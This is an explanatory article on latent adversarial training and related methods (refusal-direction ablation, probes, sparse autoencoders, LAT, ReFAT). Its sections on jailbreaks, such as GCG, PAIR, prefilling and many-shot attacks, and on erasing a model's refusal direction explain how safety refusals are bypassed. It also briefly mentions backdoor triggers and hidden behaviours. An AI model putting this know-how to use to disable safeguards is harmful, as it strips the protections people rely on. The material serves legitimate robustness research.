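# What Latent Adversarial Training Does to the Internal Representations of Language Models

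## How language models represent information, and how researchers measure it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Companies build chat assistants by fine-tuning such a model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples until it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Latent adversarial training is a form of fine-tuning in which developers train the model to behave well while an optimised disturbance of limited size alters its internal activations.

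Fine-tuning can stop a model from giving harmful answers while barely changing how it internally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can change that distinction too. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to examine what the network computes while producing an answer. Most of their tools use ordinary geometry, and each can be illustrated with just three numbers, although a real model handles thousands at a time.

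### From text to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. The list that a model computes for a token at a given layer is called an activation. It is a vector, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

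Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is a token's activation after layer l. The term aₗ comes from the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and mₗ comes from a second module that processes each token separately. Each layer adds to the activation it receives rather than replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Anyone with access to the model's weights can edit the stream partway through the model and see how the output changes. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. Studies of refusal usually read the activation at the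 end of the user's request, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply.

### Refusal training, jailbreaks and attack success rate

A network that has only learned to predict web text will continue a harmful request much as it would any other. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which is called refusal training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers do this both before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. Some also mix in harmless prompts that look harmful, so that the model does not learn to refuse harmless requests. Researchers disagree about how deeply this training changes the model. Some describe fine-tuning as a wrapper around unchanged abilities,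 while others have found changes in the internal representations.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Yu and colleagues tested four very different methods: a search that uses the model's own gradients to find a string of tokens, a second language model that rewrites the request over several rounds, a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts, and a fixed set of human-written templates. Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests it gets the model to answer.

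The ASR depends on which requests are used and how the responses are judged. Yu and colleagues took 400 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and used its automatic classifier to judge each response. Other groups count refusals instead, but a refusal rate is not simply 100% minus the ASR, because a damaged model can produce gibberish that neither refuses nor helps.

### Concepts as directions

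Most of the tools below rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this as a sum. If an input involves the concepts C₁ to Cₙ, and each concept Cᵢ has its own vector cᵢ, then the activation is h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. Early evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly equal to the vector from "man" to "woman". A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, because directions only have to be nearly perpendicular to stay distinguishable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, under the hypothesis, the number of concepts a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

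The linear representation hypothesis is false if it means that models encode every concept as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim, that models encode some concepts as directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. The choice of concept can matter a great deal. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers trained a small network on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations. A linear readout was right 62 to 75% of the time when it classified pieces as black or white, but 99% of the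 time, at the fourth of seven layers, when it classified them as "my" pieces or "your" pieces. The network did represent the board linearly, but by whose pieces they were rather than by colour.

### Finding a direction and removing it

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Collect activations on two sets of prompts, for instance harmful and harmless requests, average each set, and subtract:

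d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), r = d / ‖d‖

The symbol ‖d‖ stands for the length of d, so r points the same way as d but has length 1. Suppose each activation had three numbers, two harmful requests gave (5, 5, 1) and (3, 5, 3), and two harmless ones gave (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 2). The averages are (4, 5, 2) and (1, 1, 2). Then d = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number is 0 because its average is the same in both sets. When the two sets are harmful and harmless requests, r is the refusal direction, which some papers call the refusal feature.

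The method captures every average difference between the sets, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts are also longer, or if more of them are requests for code, d will reflect that too. Abbas and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They acknowledge that they cannot be certain what the resulting direction means.

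Directional ablation tests whether the model uses the direction. It removes from an activation x whatever lies along r and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The dot product r · x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (5, 5, 1), it is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7, so x′ = (5, 5, 1) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 1). The new activation has no component along r, and everything perpendicular to r, including the third number, is unchanged. In practice, researchers apply this at every layer and every token, since later layers could otherwise add the component back.

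Setting the component to zero can make an activation unlike a typical harmless one. In the example, the harmless average has a component of 1.4 along r. Yu and colleagues found in small early experiments that plain removal noticeably degraded their models, and they add the harmless average's component along r back afterwards, which here gives (1.64, 0.52, 1).

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used these two steps on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors from a small set of harmful and harmless instructions and selected one direction. Erasing this direction from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The experiment needs no further training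 and little data. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, which they say matches the public code from the 2024 paper.

This evidence is causal, unlike most findings about the internals of language models, and the number of models tested makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of one training run. However, removing the direction did not eliminate refusal in every replication. When Abbas and colleagues computed a direction at layer 14 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and removed it at all layers, the model still refused 20.38% of 520 harmful requests.

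Later work has mostly questioned whether refusal depends on a single direction. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and computed a direction for each in Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Values were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Removing the safety direction nearly abolished safety refusals, but the refusal rate stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

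*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two further objections. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each control refusal, so the difference-in-means direction is one of many. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens that follow it, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Because harmful requests are also the ones that models refuse, r, as a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, can mix harmfulness with refusal. These results don't contradict the 2024 finding that one direction is enough to switch safety refusals off, but that finding does not establish that the direction represents refusal, or that nothing else does.

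### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. It computes a score, w · x + b, where x is the activation and the weights w and offset b are learned in training. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the input has the property. With w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −3.9, the harmful activation (5, 5, 1) from the example above scores 7 − 3.9 = 3.1, and the harmless activation (2, 1, 2) scores 2 − 3.9 = −1.9, so the probe classifies both correctly.

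A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference is called selectivity. If a probe reaches 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its high accuracy is only weak evidence about the model's representations. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity, which is one reason researchers keep using linear probes.

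A selective and accurate probe shows that information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces this problem to the procedure. Researchers train the model, freeze it, and then train the probe separately, so the probe never involves the model's own predictions. In a synthetic experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even though it was random noise with respect to the network's task. Networks with smaller representations carried less of this incidental information, so the wide activations of a modern language model presumably carry a lot.

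A failed probe is also weak evidence, because it shows only that no linear readout works at the layer and token tested. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a representation forms and whether the model uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention such as ablation.

### Singular value decomposition

The difference in means always returns one direction, even if the two sets of prompts differ in twenty ways. To see how many directions matter, researchers pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one, subtract the activations, and stack the differences into a table A with one row per pair. Singular value decomposition rewrites the table as a sum:

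A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in activation space, perpendicular to all the others. The corresponding u shows how strongly each pair follows that direction, and the singular value σ measures how much of the table lies along it. Components are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The explained variance of component i is its share of the sum of squared singular values, pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

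If four pairs have the differences (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), the singular values are 4, 2 and 0, and their squares give shares of 80%, 20% and 0%. Effective rank summarizes these shares in one number. A common version is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where the pᵢ are the shares. It equals 1 when one direction has the entire share and 3 when three directions have equal shares; here it is about 1.65. Other versions use the singular values without squaring them, so effective ranks from two papers can be compared only if the papers use the same formula.

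Subtracting the average row first also changes the result substantially. Without this step, the leading component in this example is (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the difference in means. Subtracting the average removes that component and leaves only the second direction, which then accounts for 100% of the variance.

In the Llama 2 chat model, Abbas and colleagues found that the leading component explained 49.43% of the variance in harmful–harmless differences and the next one 4.76%. About half of the variance therefore lies outside the leading component, with no other component explaining more than 5%. The decomposition measures how concentrated a difference is, but it does not show what the directions mean or whether the model uses them. A component can explain a large share of the variance just because of a systematic difference in phrasing.

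### Sparse autoencoders

With the tools so far, a researcher has to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to find the concepts itself. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₖvₖ

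Each latent j has its own direction vⱼ, and b is a constant offset. Training pushes x̂ close to x and penalises the use of many latents at once. Suppose b is zero and an autoencoder has learned the four directions (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). It can rebuild x = (3, 4, 2) with z = (5, 2, 0, 0), which uses two active latents, while the ordinary axes would need three. A person then reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and names the latent.

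Joad and colleagues used this method to investigate why 11 different directions have much the same effect on refusal. They found a core set of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of latents specific to particular topics or styles. Adding a single vector changes all of these latents at once, so steering and ablation alone would not reveal this structure.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the mechanisms inside neural networks, describes several known faults in the method: latents that never activate, duplicate latents, concepts that split into several latents or are absorbed into a more specific one, and dictionaries that change with the random seed used in training. Because the dictionary depends on the seed, it is hard to treat any one dictionary as the model's own vocabulary. An autoencoder is also specific to the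 model whose activations it was trained on. Joad and colleagues left one of their three models out of this analysis because they found no public autoencoder for that exact version. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning raises the same difficulty, since fine-tuning produces a new version.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the general method for making a network robust: attack it during training, and train it on the attacks. Abbas and colleagues give the standard objective, in which x is an input, y the desired output, f the model with weights θ, and L the loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong:

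min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation simulates an attack by searching, for each training example, for the disturbance δ that raises the loss most within the size limit ε. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss under that disturbance. In practice, training alternates between the two, taking a few gradient steps on δ and then one on the weights.

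Adversarial training is harder with text because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. One option is to run real jailbreak searches during training, but Yu and colleagues point out that a single attack can take thousands of model evaluations. Many researchers instead perturb the embeddings, which are numbers. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of later layers.

The three-number example also shows how such training could make a model more resistant to attack without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe gave the harmful activation (5, 5, 1) a score of 3.1. Since w has length 1, a disturbance must be at least 3.1 long to push that activation across the boundary. A model that acted on this score would withstand any attack with ε = 1 but could fail under one with ε = 4. If training doubled every activation and moved the boundary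 to match, the necessary disturbance would double to 6.2, but every request would stay on the same side, including any harmful request wrongly placed among the harmless ones. Training might instead move the boundary to where a person would draw it, and a test that measures only resistance to attack could give the same result in both cases.

Does latent adversarial training give a language model representations of refusal, backdoor triggers and supposedly forgotten knowledge that match the distinctions people draw, or does it only make the model's existing representations harder to disturb?

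## Untargeted and targeted latent adversarial training

A model that behaves well on every input its developers try can still behave badly on one they never thought of. Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this a particularly concerning way for an advanced AI system to fail. Ordinary adversarial training only helps if the attack finds the bad input during training, and there are far too many possible texts to search. To make the search easier, Paul Christiano had suggested that the adversary look for a "pseudo-input", a partial description that covers many possible inputs, and that developers train the model to behave acceptably on that.

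Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, apply a similar relaxation to activations. They argue that a model's inner layers work with a compressed version of the input, so a small change to an activation may set off a behaviour whose trigger in the text would be very hard to find. Some perturbed activations correspond to no text, because a layer can't produce every possible vector. Casper and colleagues accept this because they want the model to cope with jailbreaks, backdoor triggers and other inputs that its developers failed to foresee, and they don't aim to stop someone who can edit activations.

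### Disturbing the embeddings

The simplest place to add a disturbance is the embeddings. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) developed this version in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* as a replacement for R2D2 that needs less compute. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, trains the model against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided token search. One GCG attack takes about 2,570 passes through the model, while an attack on the embeddings takes 20.

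Xhonneux and colleagues let the adversary move each token's embedding by 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length, in ten gradient steps, so as to make one specific harmful answer more likely. They then train the model with two losses that they adapted from R2D2:

toward loss = −log P(safe answer | disturbed prompt)

away loss = log P(harmful answer | disturbed prompt)

Lowering the toward loss makes the refusal more likely, and lowering the away loss makes the harmful answer less likely. The away loss can fall without limit as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero, so a cut-off nearly switches it off once it is low enough. A third loss trains the model on ordinary conversations, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything.

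The resulting models resisted text attacks that were not used in training. On the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, an attack called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 10% of the time after embedding training and 40% of the time after R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 requests to save compute, so the difference is 12 requests. Better evidence that the disturbances matter is that their 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gained no robustness from the same fine-tuning without an attack. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points.

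Most requests in HarmBench are commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with the R2D2 model and their own models, they found that the models tended to refuse commands and to answer the same requests phrased politely, whether or not the request was harmful. For example, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" To that extent, the models were responding to grammar, which was correlated with harm in the training data. The embedding-trained models refused far fewer harmless commands than the R2D2 model did.

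Researchers only partly understand why resistance to disturbed embeddings carries over to altered text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this in a simplified linear-attention model that learns from examples in its prompt. The model trains with disturbances to the embeddings of all the examples, then faces an attacker who alters the last few examples themselves. The analysis gives a reason for the carry-over in that setting, which is much simpler than a chat model refusing a request. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 method called MixAT improves on embedding training by mixing in some real text attacks, with a similar running time. If so, training on disturbed embeddings alone misses some of the effects of altered text.

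### One step of latent adversarial training

LAT moves the disturbance deeper into the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) split the model into two functions, f and g. f turns text into activations at a chosen layer, and g turns those activations into probabilities for the next token. If the split comes after layer 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers, f contains the embedding step and the first 8 layers, and g contains the other 24. The undisturbed model computes g(f(x)), and the disturbed one computes g(f(x) + δ), where δ has one vector for each prompt token.

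A single step of training goes as follows:

1. Run the prompt through f and keep the activations f(x).
2. Compute the adversary's loss on g(f(x) + δ), find its gradient with respect to δ, and move δ a small step in the direction that serves the adversary. The model's weights stay as they are.
3. If δ is now longer than the limit ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
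4. Hold δ fixed, compute the model's own loss, and update the weights of both f and g.

Steps 2 and 3 are called projected gradient descent. The allowed disturbances form an L2 ball, meaning all those with ordinary length at most ε. For example, if ε = 1.2, a δ of (−1.5, 0.8) has length 1.7, so step 3 shrinks it to about (−1.06, 0.56). He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight rounds of these steps take about two thirds of the computation in LAT.

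The untargeted and targeted forms differ in step 2. If y is the desired answer, ỹ a specific unwanted one, and L the loss, the adversaries solve

untargeted: max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

targeted: min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in both cases. The untargeted adversary makes the desired answer unlikely and is indifferent to what replaces it. Casper and colleagues used this form and left targeted attacks to future work, which Sheshadri and colleagues then took up. (Yu and colleagues' refusal-ablation training skips the search and removes the refusal direction instead.)

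For refusal training, Sheshadri and colleagues give the targeted adversary a loss with two parts. Writing c for the refusal and r for the harmful answer,

L_attack = −log P(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(c | f(x) + δ))

The model's loss under the disturbance is the same expression with c and r swapped, so that its first term is a toward loss and its second an away loss:

L_defence = −log P(c | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(r | f(x) + δ))

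This away loss is −log(1 − P), where P is the probability of the harmful answer, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues used log P. Cutting P from 1% to 0.01% lowers log P by 4.6 but lowers −log(1 − P) by only 0.01, so −log(1 − P) barely pushes down a harmful answer that is already unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried −log(1 − P) but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues got it to work, so its success probably depends on the other settings.

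They also add a benign loss, which they always compute without a disturbance. In one version, this loss is ordinary fine-tuning on helpful replies. In the other, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and current models' predictions on harmless prompts, which is zero when the predictions match exactly. They used the fine-tuning version for Llama 2 and the KL version for Llama 3, and generally got better results with the KL version.

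They disturb only the prompt tokens, because the adversary and the model are optimized toward different replies. They disturb four evenly spaced layers at once, because this usually worked better than disturbing one, and limit the size of the disturbance separately at each layer. There is no principled way to choose the limit, so they tried a range of values. Casper and colleagues also clipped each disturbed activation to the range of values in the undisturbed batch, so that attacks would not push activations into regions the model never uses.

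With a fixed limit, training can also reduce the perturbation's effect by lengthening the activations, as in the doubling example from the previous section, because step 4 updates f as well as g. The losses above don't discourage this because they depend only on the model's outputs.

### What each adversary teaches

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (x, y), and the model can respond to a harmful request with a refusal, a harmful answer or gibberish. The refusal's score exceeds the harmful answer's by 2x and the gibberish's by 2y, so at (1, 0.5) the refusal leads by 2 and 1, respectively. The table shows the resulting probabilities before and after an attack with ε = 1.2.

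| | Activation | Refusal | Harmful answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | (1, 0.5) | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Untargeted | (1, −0.7) | 19% | 3% | 78% |
| Targeted | (−0.2, 0.5) | 35% | 52% | 13% |

The untargeted adversary does best by lowering y. Gibberish is the refusal's closest competitor, so each unit of disturbance spent on y reduces the refusal's probability by more than a unit spent on x. The targeted adversary lowers x until the harmful answer overtakes the refusal, which happens at x = 0. (The exact optima tilt slightly, by about 0.04 in x for the first and 0.22 in y for the second, but the same replies win.)

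The model then trains at the disturbed point, so the weight update depends on the disturbance the adversary found. The gradient of the toward loss pushes down each wrong reply's score in proportion to its current probability. After the untargeted attack, it pushes gibberish down with strength 0.78 and the harmful answer with strength 0.03. After the targeted attack, the toward and away losses together push the harmful answer down with strength 1.04 and barely change gibberish's score. Untargeted training therefore mostly teaches the model to keep refusing when something scrambles its processing, which is not much use against a jailbreak. Targeted training is more useful because it mostly teaches the model to keep refusing when something pushes it toward compliance.

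This example exaggerates the difference in one respect. If untargeted training continued until the refusal's lead over gibberish had grown from 1 to more than 2, the harmful answer would become the closest competitor and the adversary would start lowering x. If the activation had started at (0.5, 1), both adversaries would have lowered x from the beginning. How much the two forms differ in a real model depends on which of the many ways of not refusing lie closest to the desired behaviour.

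The untargeted form needs no example of the failure, which is an advantage when a developer doesn't know what a hidden behaviour looks like and so can't write down ỹ.

### Experiments with the untargeted form

Casper and colleagues compared untargeted LAT with adversarial training on the model's inputs (embeddings, for language models) and with random perturbations of the same size. They measured how much robustness each method gained for a given loss of ordinary performance. Against unfamiliar attacks, LAT improved this trade-off by 68% more than adversarial training did in image classification, and by 1.1% more in text classification.

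They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, and then on desirable texts alone while disturbing layer 4 of 32. With one dataset, LAT made the model forget the undesirable texts more thoroughly than embedding disturbances did, for the same performance on desirable ones. With the other, all the methods gave similar trade-offs, probably because the desirable and undesirable texts were too alike. The results for removing planted backdoors also differed between the two datasets.

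These results are encouraging but not strong. Casper and colleagues tried perturbing several layers and kept one that did well, an option that embedding training doesn't have. They call LAT less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training, and they did not test it against jailbreaks.

### Jailbreak experiments with the targeted form

Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreaks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat models. They built a dataset that paired each harmful request with a harmful answer from a compliant model and a refusal from Llama 2. Their baseline was refusal training with toward and away losses but no adversary. Their full method added disturbances to the embeddings and to layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

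They then tried six attacks. One simply makes the request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. PAIR and GCG work as described above, and AutoPrompt is an older gradient-guided search for tokens. The last, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and here the researchers combined it with GCG. An automatic grader based on GPT-4o judged the replies. The attack success rates for Llama 3, averaged over three training runs for each of the two fine-tuned versions, were:

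| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Plain refusal training accounts for most of the improvement on four of the six attacks, and for all of it on direct requests. However, refusal training alone made PAIR somewhat more successful, and only the version with disturbances brought its success rate below the starting point. The full method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.5 percentage points.

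The Llama 3 comparison adds embedding and latent disturbances together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the latent ones. The Llama 2 experiments separate them, and there embedding disturbances alone produced most of the improvement on two attacks, lowering the success rate of prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3% and of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding latent disturbances gave the best average robustness, but on these attacks it could lower the success rate by only a few more percentage points.

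LAT's main advantage over R2D2 is that it needs much less computation. R2D2 cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama 2 to 7.3% and of PAIR attacks to 6.5%, and LAT did as well or better on all but one measure. Counted in passes through the model, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training, and LAT needed 9 times as much. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT, a smaller gap but still a large one for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment.

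The attack success rates are less reliable than the ranking of the training methods. When Sheshadri and colleagues switched to HarmBench's grader, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 rose from 8.9% to 54.0%. They suspected that both graders sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, but the training methods ranked similarly under each.

They also trained Llama 3 with an untargeted adversary, which only tried to stop the model from refusing. In most cases this model was as robust as the targeted one or slightly less so, and it lost less general performance, but it did much worse against prefilling and GCG. The two-number example suggests a reason. Both attacks push the model toward a particular harmful reply, and the untargeted adversary may never have done so in training. But AutoPrompt also searches for tokens that bring out a chosen reply, and the two models differed little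 against it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Which layers to disturb

The choice of layer strongly affects the results, and researchers have mostly made it by trial and error. Casper and colleagues chose a fairly early layer, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose four layers spread through the network.

He et al. provide the most direct 2026 evidence, though they studied text classifiers under attacks that add tokens to the end of the input. They freeze the model and train only a small correction to its activations, applied at the disturbed layer or a later one. Corrections in early or middle layers worked, but those in very late layers generally did not. Correcting only the last token also failed, because attention carries the disturbance over from earlier tokens.

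To save computation, He and colleagues run the attack on a pruned copy of the model, keeping only the neurons that most affect the adversary's loss. Most of these neurons are in the early and middle layers. Removing a quarter of the neurons in the modules that process each token separately cut the computation per training step by about 20%.

This evidence concerns where a defence should act, which is not quite the same as where the adversary should act. The two are related because the model can only counteract a disturbance in the layers after it. If the disturbance is at layer 30 of 32, g can do little except change how the last layers process the activation, whereas a disturbance at layer 8 trains most of the network. It is still unclear whether the preference for early and middle layers carries over from classification to refusal.

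The 2024 recipe is still in use. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use LAT to stop models from repeating private text, on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They disturb four layers, at roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth, with eight gradient steps and a limit of 2.0. They weight the toward, away and fine-tuning losses equally and give the KL loss half that weight. Unlike Sheshadri and colleagues, they compute the toward loss without a disturbance, so the model learns the safe answer under normal conditions, and only the training to suppress the leak happens under attack. These settings are a reasonable starting point, but they come from a search for good performance on one task and don't show that late layers are worth disturbing.

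### Does the training remove the harmful behaviour?

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped for more than a lower attack success rate. They started from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023), which examined how fine-tuning affects a network's abilities on artificial tasks with known rules. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying abilities. Usually the network learned a small transformation on top of them, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, and this made it look as if the ability had gone. When they fine-tuned the network further on a task where the hidden ability was useful, the ability came back within a few gradient steps. They warn that developers could accidentally undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for something unrelated.

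If refusal training only adds a wrapper, the parts of the network that produce harmful answers are still there, and a jailbreak gets around the wrapper. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT can instead help remove the "neural circuitry" responsible for the unwanted behaviour. They argue that activations represent things more abstractly than text does, so an adversary working on activations can switch the harmful behaviour on directly, without finding the right words. Training would then have to weaken the behaviour itself, since blocking particular phrasings would not help.

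The argument has a gap. In the two-number example, the harmful answer beats the refusal by 0.4 at the worst targeted disturbance, x = −0.2. Training could fix this by adding a constant 0.5 to the refusal's score on every harmful request. The refusal would then win against every disturbance the adversary can make, but the mechanism behind the harmful answer would be unchanged. The distance to compliance would grow from 1 to 1.25, just beyond the adversary's reach. Minimising the loss doesn't favour removing the mechanism over this simpler solution, except perhaps when the adversary is so strong that a constant large enough to resist it would also make the model refuse harmless requests.

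Lower attack success rates are consistent with either account. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis, and they leave the analysis of mechanisms to future work. Their manual testing counts somewhat against the stronger reading. They found the LAT-trained Llama 3 relatively hard to jailbreak, but some prompts worked, and a model can't give harmful answers with circuitry that training has removed.

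## Training a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed

Latent adversarial training spends most of its computation searching for a disturbance that makes the model misbehave. Yu and colleagues skip the search because they think they already know roughly what it would find. They argue that jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction. If so, a developer can imitate a jailbreak with little computation by removing the direction, then train the model to refuse without it. They call this method Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT).

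### How ReFAT works

A training step has four parts:

1. At every fourth step, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests through the current model, and compute the refusal direction at each layer from the difference in means.
2. Decide at random whether to ablate at this step, with probability p = 0.5.
3. If so, remove the refusal direction from the activations of the harmful requests. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this happens from layer 8 to the last layer, 32.
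4. Update the weights to make refusals more likely on harmful requests and helpful answers more likely on harmless ones.

Averaged over the random draws, the loss is

loss = −p · log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The first term trains the model to refuse without its refusal direction, and the second keeps ordinary refusals working. The third serves the same purpose as the benign loss in LAT. Yu and colleagues tried four values of p on a small set of requests and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between safety with and without attacks. They recompute the direction during training because fine-tuning changes the activations, which would soon make the original direction outdated. After training, the model runs without ablation.

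ReFAT needs no gradient search, so it adds only about half a forward pass per step to ordinary fine-tuning. LAT uses 11 forward passes and 11 backward (gradient-computing) passes per step, and R2D2 uses 2,566 forward and 6 backward. Yu and colleagues describe R2D2 as needing 1,700 times as much computation as ReFAT, but that figure counts only forward passes. Counting both kinds, the ratio is about 1,000.

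The three-number activations from the first section show what the model has to learn. The harmful ones were (5, 5, 1) and (3, 5, 3), the harmless ones were (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 2), and the refusal direction r was (0.6, 0.8, 0). For the second harmful activation, r · x = 1.8 + 4 + 0 = 5.8, so ablation gives

(3, 5, 3) − 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.48, 0.36, 3)

Adding back the harmless average's component along r, which is 1.4, gives (0.36, 1.48, 3). The same steps turn (5, 5, 1) into (1.64, 0.52, 1). The two harmful activations now average (1, 1, 2), the same as the harmless ones, so no linear readout at this layer can separate the two harmful activations from the two harmless ones. The groups still differ in the third number, which is 1 or 3 for the harmful requests and 2 for the harmless ones. To keep refusing, the model could use that difference, which takes a nonlinear step, or build a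 new signal elsewhere in the network.

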